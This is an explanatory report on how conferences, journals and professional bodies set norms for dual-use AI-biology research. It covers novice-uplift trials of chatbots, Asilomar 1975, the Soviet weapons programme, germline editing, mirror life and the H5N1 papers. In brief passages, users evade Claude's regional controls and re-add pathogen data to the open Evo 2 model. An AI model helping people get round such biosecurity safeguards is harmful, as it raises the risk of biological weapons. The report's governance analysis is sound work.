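# How conferences, journals and professional bodies set norms for dual-use AI-biology research across rival countries

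## What is dual-use AI-biology research, and what power do scientific venues have over it?

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose but produces results that someone could also use to cause harm. Biology has always included some research of this kind. For example, an account of how a virus evades the immune system helps vaccine designers, but would also help someone who wanted to make a vaccine fail. Artificial intelligence adds to this research because software can now guide people through laboratory methods they never studied and propose DNA and protein sequences that nobody has found in nature. Governments regulate some of this work and leave much of the rest to scientific venues, meaning the conferences, journals, preprint servers (websites where researchers post papers before peer review) and professional bodies through which scientists judge, publish and discuss research.

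### Terms

Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues point out in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that almost all biological research can be done at minimal risk to society, so oversight usually targets narrow classes of work. Dual use research of concern (DURC) is life-science research that someone could directly misapply, with serious and widespread effects on public health and safety. A pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP) is one that researchers have altered so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease. A 2024 US policy on both, since rescinded, gave top priority to experiments that raise pandemic potential, regardless of the starting organism. Pannu and colleagues want evaluators of AI models to take the same approach. They acknowledge that a list of named organisms sets a clear boundary, but argue that it lags behind a technology that uses parts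 from many organisms to confer new traits.

In silico research uses computation instead of laboratory experiments. Its products include models, code, datasets and genetic sequences as well as papers. Pannu and colleagues define a biological AI model as one that has been trained on substantial quantities of biological data or can manipulate such data in a meaningful way.

### Chatbots and design models

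General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on large language models (LLMs) and work mainly with text. They explain methods, summarise papers, plan experiments and suggest why an experiment has failed. In a harmless example from Anthropic, which develops Claude, the software firm Benchling uses the chatbot to help researchers structure their data and ask better questions of it.

Specialised design models generate DNA or protein sequences that a laboratory can try to build. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a benign example, in which researchers used a model named ESM3 to generate a new green fluorescent protein, a type of glowing molecule that biologists use as a marker. The protein worked, although its sequence matched that of the closest known fluorescent protein at only 58% of positions. The researchers estimated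 that natural evolution would take hundreds of millions of years to produce that much difference.

The distinction matters for venues because the two kinds of system reach the public by different routes. A few companies run the leading chatbots and can block a user, while design models come from a much more scattered group of developers. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that most such tools are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained model. The analysts who made the count also looked closely at 57 leading tools and rated 23% of them as having high potential for misuse. Developers had made 61.5% of those high-risk tools fully open source, which is only about eight tools.

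The two kinds are also becoming harder to separate. AI agents, which are chatbots that can plan and operate other software, now run design tools for users. Junior researchers used one such system, CRISPR-GPT, to carry out successful gene-editing experiments. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the AI companies' industry body, warns that combining agents with these tools may create capabilities that testers miss when they examine each part alone. Few people have studied how much a chat interface helps beginners use these tools.

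### How serious the risk looks now

In the most striking published result from design models so far, researchers used the genome models Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They based the designs on a small natural virus of this kind, and 16 proved viable in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues report that nobody has published a laboratory-confirmed case of AI designing a new human pathogen. At a workshop held by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, Lynda Stuart of the Fund for Science and Technology described AI designs as hypotheses on a computer that become a worry only when someone builds them (*Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research*, 2025). She added that AI tools cannot yet produce something as complex as a highly transmissible virus because the necessary training data are lacking.

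The evidence on chatbots is more extensive and harder to interpret. They do very well on written tests, and Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Such tests don't show whether this knowledge helps a beginner in the laboratory. The best public evidence on that question is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area with minimal laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of these, 77 had the internet plus the leading chatbots of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers, and the other 76 had only the internet. Neither group was taught any laboratory technique beyond safety. The tasks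 represented the steps a specialist takes to build a virus from its known genetic sequence, and the virus was a harmless one that gene therapists use as a carrier.

Four of the 77 chatbot users (5.2%) and five of the 76 non-users (6.6%) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, a difference that is not significant. Chatbot users did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of significance), and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, a larger share of them reached the step. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that a chatbot raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

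The result makes a very large effect unlikely for these novices with these models, but it does not prove that chatbots don't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real project harder, and it tested models that are now dated.

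Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks for the DNA-assembly task. The original coding counted 56 chatbot users who asked for the right materials. Only 12 succeeded, which suggested that the obstacle was a lack of practical skill. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used ingredients and a method that could have worked, and 12 successes out of 29 is a rate of 41%. Bad advice from the chatbots therefore explains part of the failure, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 41% probably overstates how well novices in general would do, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more able. Still, the result weakens the view that "tacit knowledge", the know-how that comes only with practice, will stop beginners from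 succeeding. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills. All of these writers publish through SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. A new trial with current models would settle the argument. Participants in the original trial used systems such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, but by November 2026 the same companies were offering Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra (Zvi, *AI #195*).

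Developers' statements sound more serious than the trial's results. In 2025 OpenAI applied its "High capability" safeguards to ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5-Thinking as a precaution, while saying that it lacked definitive evidence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that further testing would show dangerous capability. Google DeepMind added mitigations after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached an early-warning threshold. These companies were saying that they could not show their models were safe, which is a much weaker claim than having shown that they were dangerous. By 2026 the wording was stronger. Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing, as quoted in Sputnik's *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), a report from a Russian state outlet, says its most capable models "have demonstrated" capabilities that could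 give malicious actors "meaningful assistance" with biological and other weapons. Companies write such filings partly to protect themselves against later complaints from investors, and the quoted passage contains no measurements.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides more concrete cases. It covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases involving biology. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, the users were working scientists, and the company said it could not assert that they meant harm. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* adds that users had evaded the controls that keep Claude out of certain regions, and that Anthropic found about 35 research efforts of possible concern in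 a 30-day period. It also reports that one user wanted help with a grant application for research on the chikungunya virus, which a secret weapons programme would be unlikely to write. These cases show that scientists can use a chatbot for sensitive research, but they don't establish what the research was for.

The trial measured an effect against a proper comparison group, but the models it tested are now old, while the companies' claims about newer models rest on evidence that outsiders mostly cannot check. Bengio and colleagues note that developers report their tests in varying detail and sometimes withhold results as too sensitive. Thresholds also change, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated one for novel biological and chemical weapons. Evidence that AI helps with computer-based work in biology is fairly strong. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which novices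 with chatbots were about four times as accurate on such tasks as novices with the internet alone. There is no public evidence that AI lets a beginner make a dangerous pathogen. The trial and the companies' safety decisions also provide little evidence about trained scientists with design models and access to a laboratory, who matter most to journals and conferences.

### Norms, laws and the Biological Weapons Convention

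A norm is a rule that members of a community expect each other to follow, whether or not a law requires it. A state makes laws and enforces them through courts and penalties, but only on people within its reach. Scientists can enforce a norm by declining to publish, invite, cite or hire colleagues who ignore it. These sanctions are weaker than legal penalties, but they can work across borders, because biologists in Shanghai and Boston may submit to the same journal even though they are subject to different laws.

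Computational biology already has a strong norm of openness. Feilim Mac Gabhann of the journal *PLOS Computational Biology* told the National Academies workshop that 98% of published studies in the field share their code. Sharing code lets other scientists check the work and build on it. Any norm of restraint for risky models will have to coexist with this practice, and many researchers will feel it as a loss.

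The main international law on the subject is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975. States that join it promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, or weapons to deliver them. The ban depends on purpose, so it allows peaceful research. The treaty also has no verification body to inspect laboratories, so governments, institutions and scientists still make the daily decisions about what to study, publish and share.

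### What a venue can do

A venue's most obvious power is to reject a paper. Journals reject papers every day for poor quality, and editors can also reject them because of risk. Valda Vinson of *Science* told the workshop that journals handle possible DURC or PEPP papers case by case and usually consult several experts on borderline ones. She said journals "don't really have a good general solution".

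A venue can also require disclosure. Most journals already make authors release data and code, and editors could use the same authority to ask what risks the authors considered, what safeguards they built, or why they have held something back. Vinson listed three grounds on which authors ask for an exception to the sharing rule: intellectual property, privacy, and biosecurity. Editors often reject the first as insufficient. Requiring disclosure is easier for a venue than refusing a paper, because the paper still appears and the author has a reason to cooperate.

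Venues also have power because they confer status. A paper in a leading journal or a talk at a leading conference helps a scientist win jobs, grants and students, so researchers will put up with a fair amount of paperwork to get one. A venue's other requirements depend on this status, because they have no force over researchers who don't want to publish or speak there.

Finally, venues bring people together. A journal editor and an ethicist co-chaired the workshop, and one panel included a modeller from Los Alamos National Laboratory and specialists in biosecurity and protein design. People who meet this way can agree on a rule before any government has drafted one, and can later notice who breaks it. Scientific meetings may be one of the few places where people from rival countries have such conversations.

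### Where that power runs out

By the time a journal or conference receives a manuscript, the researchers have usually finished the experiments, trained the model and shown the results to colleagues, so many editors regard publication as too late a checkpoint. Rejecting a paper can limit how far its method spreads, but it cannot undo the work.

A venue also cannot inspect a laboratory. Alex John London of Carnegie Mellon University, the workshop's other co-chair, distinguished conducting research from disseminating it, and a venue's authority is almost entirely over dissemination. Reviewers read what authors choose to submit. If a paper omits an experiment or misdescribes who can download a model, an editor has no right to enter the laboratory and check.

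An author refused by one venue can go to another. London's list of outlets for in silico work includes preprints, conference talks, the code site GitHub, the model-sharing site Hugging Face, blogs and social media, and several of these have no editor. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University warned the workshop that work scientists stop in the United States can continue in other countries. She also said that restriction has drawbacks, and blamed gaps in what scientists know about the H5N1 bird flu virus partly on how hard it has become to study.

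## What did earlier conferences of biologists achieve?

Biologists used conferences to set limits on their own research long before AI entered the field. The best-known attempt was held in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. People who want rules for a new technology still ask for "another Asilomar", usually meaning a meeting at which scientists agree to restrain themselves. Scientists wrote the rules at Asilomar, but the agencies that funded their research gave those rules most of their force.

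### Asilomar, 1975

The dispute was about recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Donald Fredrickson describes how the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object, and how Berg consulted other colleagues and then postponed that part of the work. Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, from 1975 to 1981, so he is a well-informed witness but not a neutral one.

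In the same year, Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, was reluctant to share certain hybrid viruses unless the recipients acknowledged the hazard and agreed to take precautions. James Watson, who ran the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, listed ways he could force Lewis to hand them over. NIH eventually backed Lewis and made outside laboratories sign a memorandum before they received samples. According to Fredrickson, some researchers then did not comply with it.

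The wider argument started at a small research meeting in June 1973, where Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco described an enzyme that made it easy to splice DNA from different sources. Two of his listeners asked the chairs to add a discussion of the hazards. The participants still present the next morning voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the problem and to publish their request. The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a few colleagues. In July 1974 they published a letter asking scientists worldwide to join a moratorium, or temporary halt, on two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin-making ability they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to other viral DNA or to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that can pass between bacteria. Berg's group also asked NIH to set up an advisory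 committee and proposed an international meeting in early 1975.

A few Americans had no authority to stop research in other countries, and some foreign scientists resented the attempt. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, complained that the statement was pompous. Others cooperated quickly. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama gave up experiments he had already begun and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter limits. In France, the state body that reviewed research grants imposed a similar halt that summer. Nobody inspected laboratories, so most of the evidence that scientists kept to the moratorium is their own testimony. The promise was also fairly easy to keep, because it covered only some experiments and the meeting that could end it was seven months away. In 2012, influenza researchers similarly paused some of their work on H5N1.

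*Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants: 83 from US institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the news media. The organisers invited people who were doing the research or planning to, along with experts on its hazards, and did not seek official delegates from governments or scientific bodies. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025), the historian Matthew Cobb observes that nobody came from China or the Global South. An activist group called Science for the People sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own. The participants received copies but never formally discussed it. The technical expertise was also narrower than the guest list suggests. When Anderson asked one panel which of its members had handled organisms that cause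 epidemics, they admitted that they had too little experience of it.

The participants agreed on a way of sorting experiments. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, and described four levels of containment.

| Level | Experiments it was meant for | Main precautions |
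|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards can be judged accurately and should be very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New kinds of organism that are unlikely to be more harmful or harder to treat | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates fine droplets |
| Moderate | A real chance of producing something that causes disease or ecological damage | Gloves, negative air pressure, host organisms that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
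| High | Possible harm could be severe | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened hosts |

Work on DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature could go ahead at the lowest level of containment. DNA from mammals and birds needed moderate containment and weakened hosts, because it might carry hidden viruses. The participants deferred a few experiments, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and cloning toxin genes.

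The weakened hosts were an important part of the agreement. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, led a session on designing bacteria and viruses that would die if they escaped. Some participants stayed up that night sketching one. The weakened hosts gave people who wanted to resume work a technical problem to solve, instead of a choice between stopping and ignoring the danger. The sliding scale had a similar effect, since scientists could disagree about the size of a risk and still accept that riskier work needed stronger barriers. Berg later said that this idea had changed the course of the debate.

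The agreement was less solid than its reputation suggests. On the evening before the final session, a panel of lawyers told the scientists about negligence, liability and the government agencies that might regulate them. Cobb argues that most participants accepted rules because they feared harsher ones from Washington. The organisers wrote a draft overnight, and the next morning participants overwhelmingly approved Brenner's proposition: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Berg then called for a show of hands on the whole provisional statement, while Stanley Cohen of Stanford protested that he could not support something without seeing its wording. Only four or five people voted against it, including Watson and Cohen. Anderson, who found the meeting faintly comic, voted in favour because he had not had time to consider the issues.

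The day after the conference ended, NIH's new advisory committee met for the first time and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. NIH issued its full guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants (South Seattle Emerald, *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar*, 2025). Researchers who ignored them now risked losing funding as well as the good opinion of colleagues. A French expert committee used the Asilomar guidelines to define its own safety limits. NIH did not substantially relax the restrictions until the end of 1978. Cobb (2025) writes in *Money and murder* that the safety protocols remain in force in the United States and have hugely influenced rules elsewhere.

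The conference did much less to settle how anyone would check compliance. Berg and colleagues dropped one section of the draft from the published statement, partly because the participants had never discussed it and partly because it suited mainly American institutions. They sent the Academy a separate outline of how monitoring might work. The statement left the matter in other countries to national bodies and expressed the hope that formal and informal contacts would keep their standards consistent. That hope was reasonable in 1975, when most leading laboratories were in allied countries and NIH grants supported some of the European ones.

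The organisers also kept difficult subjects off the agenda. Stanford and the University of California had applied for a patent on a key method of recombinant DNA, which later earned them and its inventors about $255 million. Berg found out a few weeks before the meeting and kept quiet, because the news would have made the scientists' wish to end the moratorium look like greed. The historian Susan Wright, quoted in *spineless again*, a post by the advocacy group Biosafety Now, argues that the meeting was meant to support an existing decision that NIH would develop voluntary controls, and that the organisers had to exclude future military, industrial and medical uses from discussion. Her explanation of their motives is open to dispute, but they did exclude weapons, and later had a particular reason to regret it.

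### The Soviet delegates

Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states, came into effect only a month after Asilomar, which individual scientists had organised. Governments had already signed the treaty when the scientists met, so the organisers could treat weapons as a settled question.

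Five Soviet scientists attended, according to Fredrickson's list. At the close, their spokesman, the chemist A. A. Bayev, said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community, and that he and his colleagues agreed with the consensus. By then their government had secretly decided to use the technique under discussion to make weapons. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates that decision to between 1969 and 1971. The aim was to engineer bacteria and viruses better suited to military use than natural strains. The programme became the largest in the world and ran for more than 20 years, until President Boris Yeltsin ordered it to stop and admitted in 1992 that it had broken the treaty.

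Zilinskas assigns much of the responsibility to the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who advised the Soviet leadership. Soviet genetics had never recovered from Stalin's attacks on it, and Ovchinnikov saw military money as the quickest way to catch up with the West. Former colleagues remembered him saying that the Party would not fund ten medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas allows that he may never have said it. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat. *Nuclear blindness*, a history of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, describes how this network hid weapons research behind nominally civilian biotechnology and pharmaceutical enterprises. A foreign biologist dealing with such a laboratory would have seen only its civilian side.

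It is harder to establish how much the five delegates knew. Two of them worked at the Shemyakin Institute in Moscow, which Ovchinnikov once directed. A later director named it among the main institutions that carried out three secret decrees, the first from 1973, although he described their subject as biosecurity. Cobb says more directly that members of the delegation were involved in the weapons programme. South Seattle Emerald reports that they hid their connections, but its article summarises Cobb and is not independent confirmation. The Soviet documents remain classified, and Zilinskas relied on defectors, memoirs and interviews. There is no serious doubt that the programme existed, and there is good evidence that the institute took part, but the public evidence about each delegate's role is weaker.

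The delegates did not necessarily break the norm they had endorsed, though people often cite the episode as proof that norms among scientists cannot survive contact with a hostile state. The Asilomar statement was about accidents, and a state that grows dangerous pathogens has its own reasons to contain them. A Soviet laboratory could have followed every containment rule in the statement while working on a weapon. The Soviet Union did, however, break the treaty. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, a history of the conference, reports that in 1980 the treaty's members formally agreed that it covered weapons made with recombinant DNA. This closed a legal gap, but without inspectors it had no visible effect on the Soviet programme.

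The safety norm probably suited everyone who accepted it. A norm against weapons would have required Soviet scientists to refuse their government, which controlled their salaries, laboratories and appointments, while a foreign conference could offer them little more than esteem. The security service also kept telling scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was still doing the same work, although President Richard Nixon had ended the American weapons programme in 1969 and reporters had watched the destruction of its stocks. Soviet officials toured a former US weapons site in 1972 and showed no sign of being impressed. Public restraint by one side did not reassure the other, and friendly contact between individual biologists gave neither side any way to check what the other was doing.

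### The human genome editing summits

The Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui broke a norm on germline editing and then announced it himself, whereas Soviet weapons scientists had needed secrecy. Germline editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. In 2015 the national science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a joint summit in Washington on human genome editing. Its organisers accepted laboratory research on embryos but declared it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had settled the questions of safety and society broadly agreed that it was acceptable.

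Chinese scientists therefore helped set this norm from the beginning, which they had not done at Asilomar. But the 2015 organisers had no counterpart to the NIH committee that adopted the Asilomar statement within a day. They left regulation to each country, and the countries had very different rules.

In November 2018, as a second summit opened in Hong Kong, He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The organisers condemned the work. A Chinese court later convicted him of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. China has since made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo.

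On one reading, the norm failed. He Jiankui knew that leading scientists opposed what he was doing, and he did it anyway in China, whose own academy of sciences had helped convene the first summit. The condemnation came too late to stop him, and the children will carry the changes for life.

The other reading is that the breach strengthened the norm. Before 2018, a scientist who ignored the summit's statement risked mainly his reputation. Afterwards, China imprisoned He and created a new criminal offence. Cobb notes that the summits, most recently in 2023, have eventually come out against germline editing, and that it is illegal in most countries. This is good evidence that official positions hardened, but weaker evidence that behaviour changed, because nobody can count the researchers who would otherwise have tried it, and anyone who has tried since has much more reason to hide it. The court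 also punished He for breaking Chinese law, so a scientist in a country without such a law would have less to fear.

The first reading fits the period before the announcement, and the second fits what governments did next. He Jiankui's behaviour also helps to explain why some people who break a norm like this one are found out and others are not. He wanted recognition from other scientists, and to get it he had to show them what he had done. Because a conference could give him that recognition, the breach came into the open within weeks of his first telling anyone publicly. The Soviet programme stayed hidden for years because its scientists had a different patron and did not need an audience.

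Chinese authorities have continued to punish gene-editing researchers. In November 2026 Fierce Biotech, citing Chinese state media, reported that the authorities had dismissed two scientists over the death of a child in a gene-editing study and barred them from government science projects. The case is unrelated to He's, but the sanction again came from the state that employed and funded the researchers.

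### Mirror life

The scientists at Asilomar and in Hong Kong were responding to something a colleague could already do, but the warning about mirror life came before anyone could make a mirror organism. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left- and right-handed versions, like gloves, and all known life uses the same versions. A mirror organism would be made entirely of the opposite versions. Its chemistry could work well, but an immune system might not detect it, because immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules.

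In December 2024 dozens of researchers described this danger in *Science*. According to WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain*, the group called for a moratorium. One member, Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, contrasted the problem with the one in 1975, when scientists were combining the properties of existing organisms. A mirror organism would have no counterpart in nature, so researchers have no experience from which to estimate how it would behave.

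Restraint was politically easier because no one had made a mirror organism when the warning appeared. Few scientists' careers depended on making one, and no company was selling a product based on one. Cobb argues more generally that people should debate a technology before it is commercialised. The Asilomar patent supports his view, since money was already influencing what the organisers felt able to say. Early restraint is also easier to enforce. Building a mirror cell would take years of expensive work, so a funder could refuse to pay for it long before a journal received a manuscript.

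Deciding where the forbidden work begins is difficult. Individual mirror-image molecules are useful, and Cobb mentions they may offer new ways of fighting infections. A chemist making a mirror-image drug and one working towards a mirror cell may need some of the same methods. Scientists could therefore agree to ban the finished organism but honestly disagree about the steps that lead to it, and those in different countries could draw the line in different places while all claiming to support the same norm.

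In 2025, one of the five themes at the anniversary meeting at Asilomar was synthetic cells and mirror life. Participants in that theme debated whether to ban the research or find a responsible way to do it, and who should decide. In June, the Institut Pasteur in Paris held an international conference on the risks of mirror life. Agreement among the people most able to build a mirror organism matters a good deal while they are few, but it will matter less if the work becomes easy enough for people who took no part in these discussions.

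### The Spirit of Asilomar, 2025

The anniversary meeting, "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology", took place in February 2025. Its leading organisers were Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University, and Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford. About 300 people from six continents attended, including scientists from China, policymakers, activists, Indigenous representatives and artists. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports a cohort of 60 "next-generation" participants.

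The meeting covered too many subjects and interests to produce a single statement, or even one for each theme. Participants drafted separate documents, revised them over the next three months and invited each other to sign. They called these documents "entreaties" so that people could support one without agreeing with every detail. The organisers published any entreaty that at least 10% of attendees endorsed. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that 27 passed.

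With 300 attendees, the ten per cent threshold meant that an entreaty needed only 30 signatures and could appear in the collection although 270 people had declined to sign it. The rule did not require anyone to count how many of them objected, whereas in 1975 Berg asked those who disagreed to raise their hands. Two entreaties that contradicted each other could both have qualified. The threshold also did little filtering, since Cobb says that participants had written nearly 30 outlines to begin with. Meeting it is useful evidence that a proposal has some serious support, but it doesn't show what the field as a whole would accept.

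In the collection's entreaty on AI and biotechnology, Vicky Yao and Todd Treangen, computer scientists at Rice, and their co-authors propose a tiered system of "data access levels" for AI models. Riskier models would have tighter limits on who could use them. The group took the idea from the biosafety levels that laboratories use worldwide, which descend partly from the four levels of 1975. They say tiers alone would not be enough and suggest adding watermarks, encryption, credential checks and a system for flagging users who raise concern.

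The entreaty also calls for companies that make DNA and other biological molecules to have screening that can recognise harmful designs, including new ones produced by AI tools. It suggests that firms keep confidential records of orders, which others could open only under agreed conditions. Yao's working group concluded that regulation should cover each stage of a tool, from data to algorithm to synthesis to use, because each carries its own risks.

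A containment level works for a bacterium because its keepers can try to keep it in the room. Developers who release a model for anyone to download cannot impose a limit on everyone else, as a case the participants discussed shows. The developers of Evo 2, the genome model described earlier, left known human viral pathogens out of its training data. Within a month of publication, according to Rice University, a user had put pathogen data back in and posted the altered model on GitHub. The developers had followed a norm of restraint, and the user undid part of it, apparently without breaking any binding rule. The case does not show how dangerous the altered model was, since adding data does not guarantee a useful new ability.

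Other entreaties condemn biological weapons and propose "red lines" for research on pathogens, meaning experiments that scientists should not do because the risks far outweigh the benefits. The Global Young Academy's *GYA Executive Committee members revisit the "Spirit of Asilomar"* names Wasim Sajjad, of Pakistan's National University of Medical Sciences, among those who worked on the red lines, whereas scientists from his part of the world had no say in the 1975 rules.

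The broader guest list did not satisfy Annick Bossu, who writes for Inf'OGM, a French organisation critical of genetic engineering. In *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream* (Bossu, 2025), she objects that the organisers again met behind closed doors with people they had selected. She acknowledges that social scientists, artists and campaigners attended but says that researchers in the technologies under discussion outnumbered them. Her deeper complaint is that nobody proposed a moratorium, as Berg's group had done in 1974. She also relays one participant's claim that the main topic was how to overcome public distrust of biotechnology. Cobb, who also attended, remembers long arguments about equity, environmental risk and weapons, so the claim may reflect which sessions that participant attended.

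Cobb lists subjects that the meeting neglected. Participants hardly discussed "gain of function" research, in which virologists alter viruses to learn how dangerous they might become, although the organisers had explicitly raised it and biologists have quarrelled bitterly over it. Cobb reports no debate on editing human embryos either, and Bossu dismisses the one entreaty on human genetic modification as empty because it merely calls for an international debate. A meeting that publishes anything 30 people will sign has little reason to make its members work through their worst disagreements.

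The main funder of the 1975 conference had a committee ready to adopt the result the next day. The 2025 entreaties do not bind the summit's attendees in either China or the United States. They went into an archive at Rice University's library, where scholars and officials can consult them. The follow-up Rice described in June 2025 consisted of talks and meetings. Campos presented the summit's results at a workshop with the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shenzhen and visited the headquarters of BGI Genomics, a large Chinese DNA-sequencing company. These contacts give Chinese scientists a chance to shape or reject the proposals before any venue makes them a requirement.

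## How do journals and preprint servers handle risky results?

Journal editors have screened biology papers for security risks for more than twenty years and have almost never rejected one for that reason. They usually ask for changes and then publish.

Journals began screening papers for dual-use risks after the anthrax letters of 2001. Gigi Gronvall told the National Academies workshop on in silico research that publishers began working together on dual-use papers and that a joint statement followed in 2003. A committee of scientists then listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved particular care, and the US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts. *Dual dual-use research of concern* summarises an early set of principles for editors. Papers had to contain enough detail for other scientists to repeat the work, and editors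 were to consider altering or refusing a paper if they expected publication to do more harm than good. These principles conflict in the hardest cases, because the details scientists need to check an experiment would also let someone repeat it to cause harm.

### The H5N1 papers, 2011–2012

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but has killed many of those it has infected. In 2011 two groups reported altered versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin submitted its paper to *Nature*. NIH had funded the research.

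That autumn the US government asked NSABB to review both manuscripts. In 2005 the board had reviewed two papers on the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic virus and recommended open publication. This time it advised the journals to publish the conclusions but remove the data that would let someone repeat the experiments. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) describes this recommendation as unprecedented.

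NIH announced the request on 20 December 2011 and said the government was working on a way to give the full details to scientists with a legitimate need for them, according to CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011). The request was not binding. The editors agreed to consider it on the condition that the influenza researchers and surveillance laboratories that needed the missing data could get it.

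In January 2012, 36 leading influenza researchers declared a 60-day moratorium on experiments on how H5N1 spreads between mammals, and they later extended it. As in 1974, scientists stopped voluntarily and for a short stated period. But the results that had caused the alarm already existed, so editors still had to decide whether to publish the two manuscripts that reported them.

On 30 December the World Health Organization (WHO) warned that the new research could undermine a framework for sharing influenza viruses agreed in 2011 (statement listed in Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, *Official Statements*, 2013). Under the framework, countries share virus samples and expect to share in the benefits, such as vaccines. A country that had supplied viruses would have had reason to object if officials in Washington decided which of its scientists could read the results.

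WHO convened a panel in early 2012 that supported full publication. According to the National Academies' *Potential Solutions and Considerations for Implementation* (2025), the record of the workshop's second day, the panel cited the research's value for public health. Kawaoka said that data he and Fouchier presented on how H5N1 was evolving in the wild had clarified the threat, but he would not give details. Paul Keim, who chaired NSABB, attended and was reportedly disappointed by the outcome (Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*).

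NSABB met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts. Its members saw new epidemiological findings, heard a classified briefing, and discussed how surveillance laboratories could use the list of mutations. One author explained that the altered virus, like the natural one, killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the nose or windpipe. When members asked about the promised system for sharing the details, officials said they were still looking for one. The board then voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after scientific review and revision.

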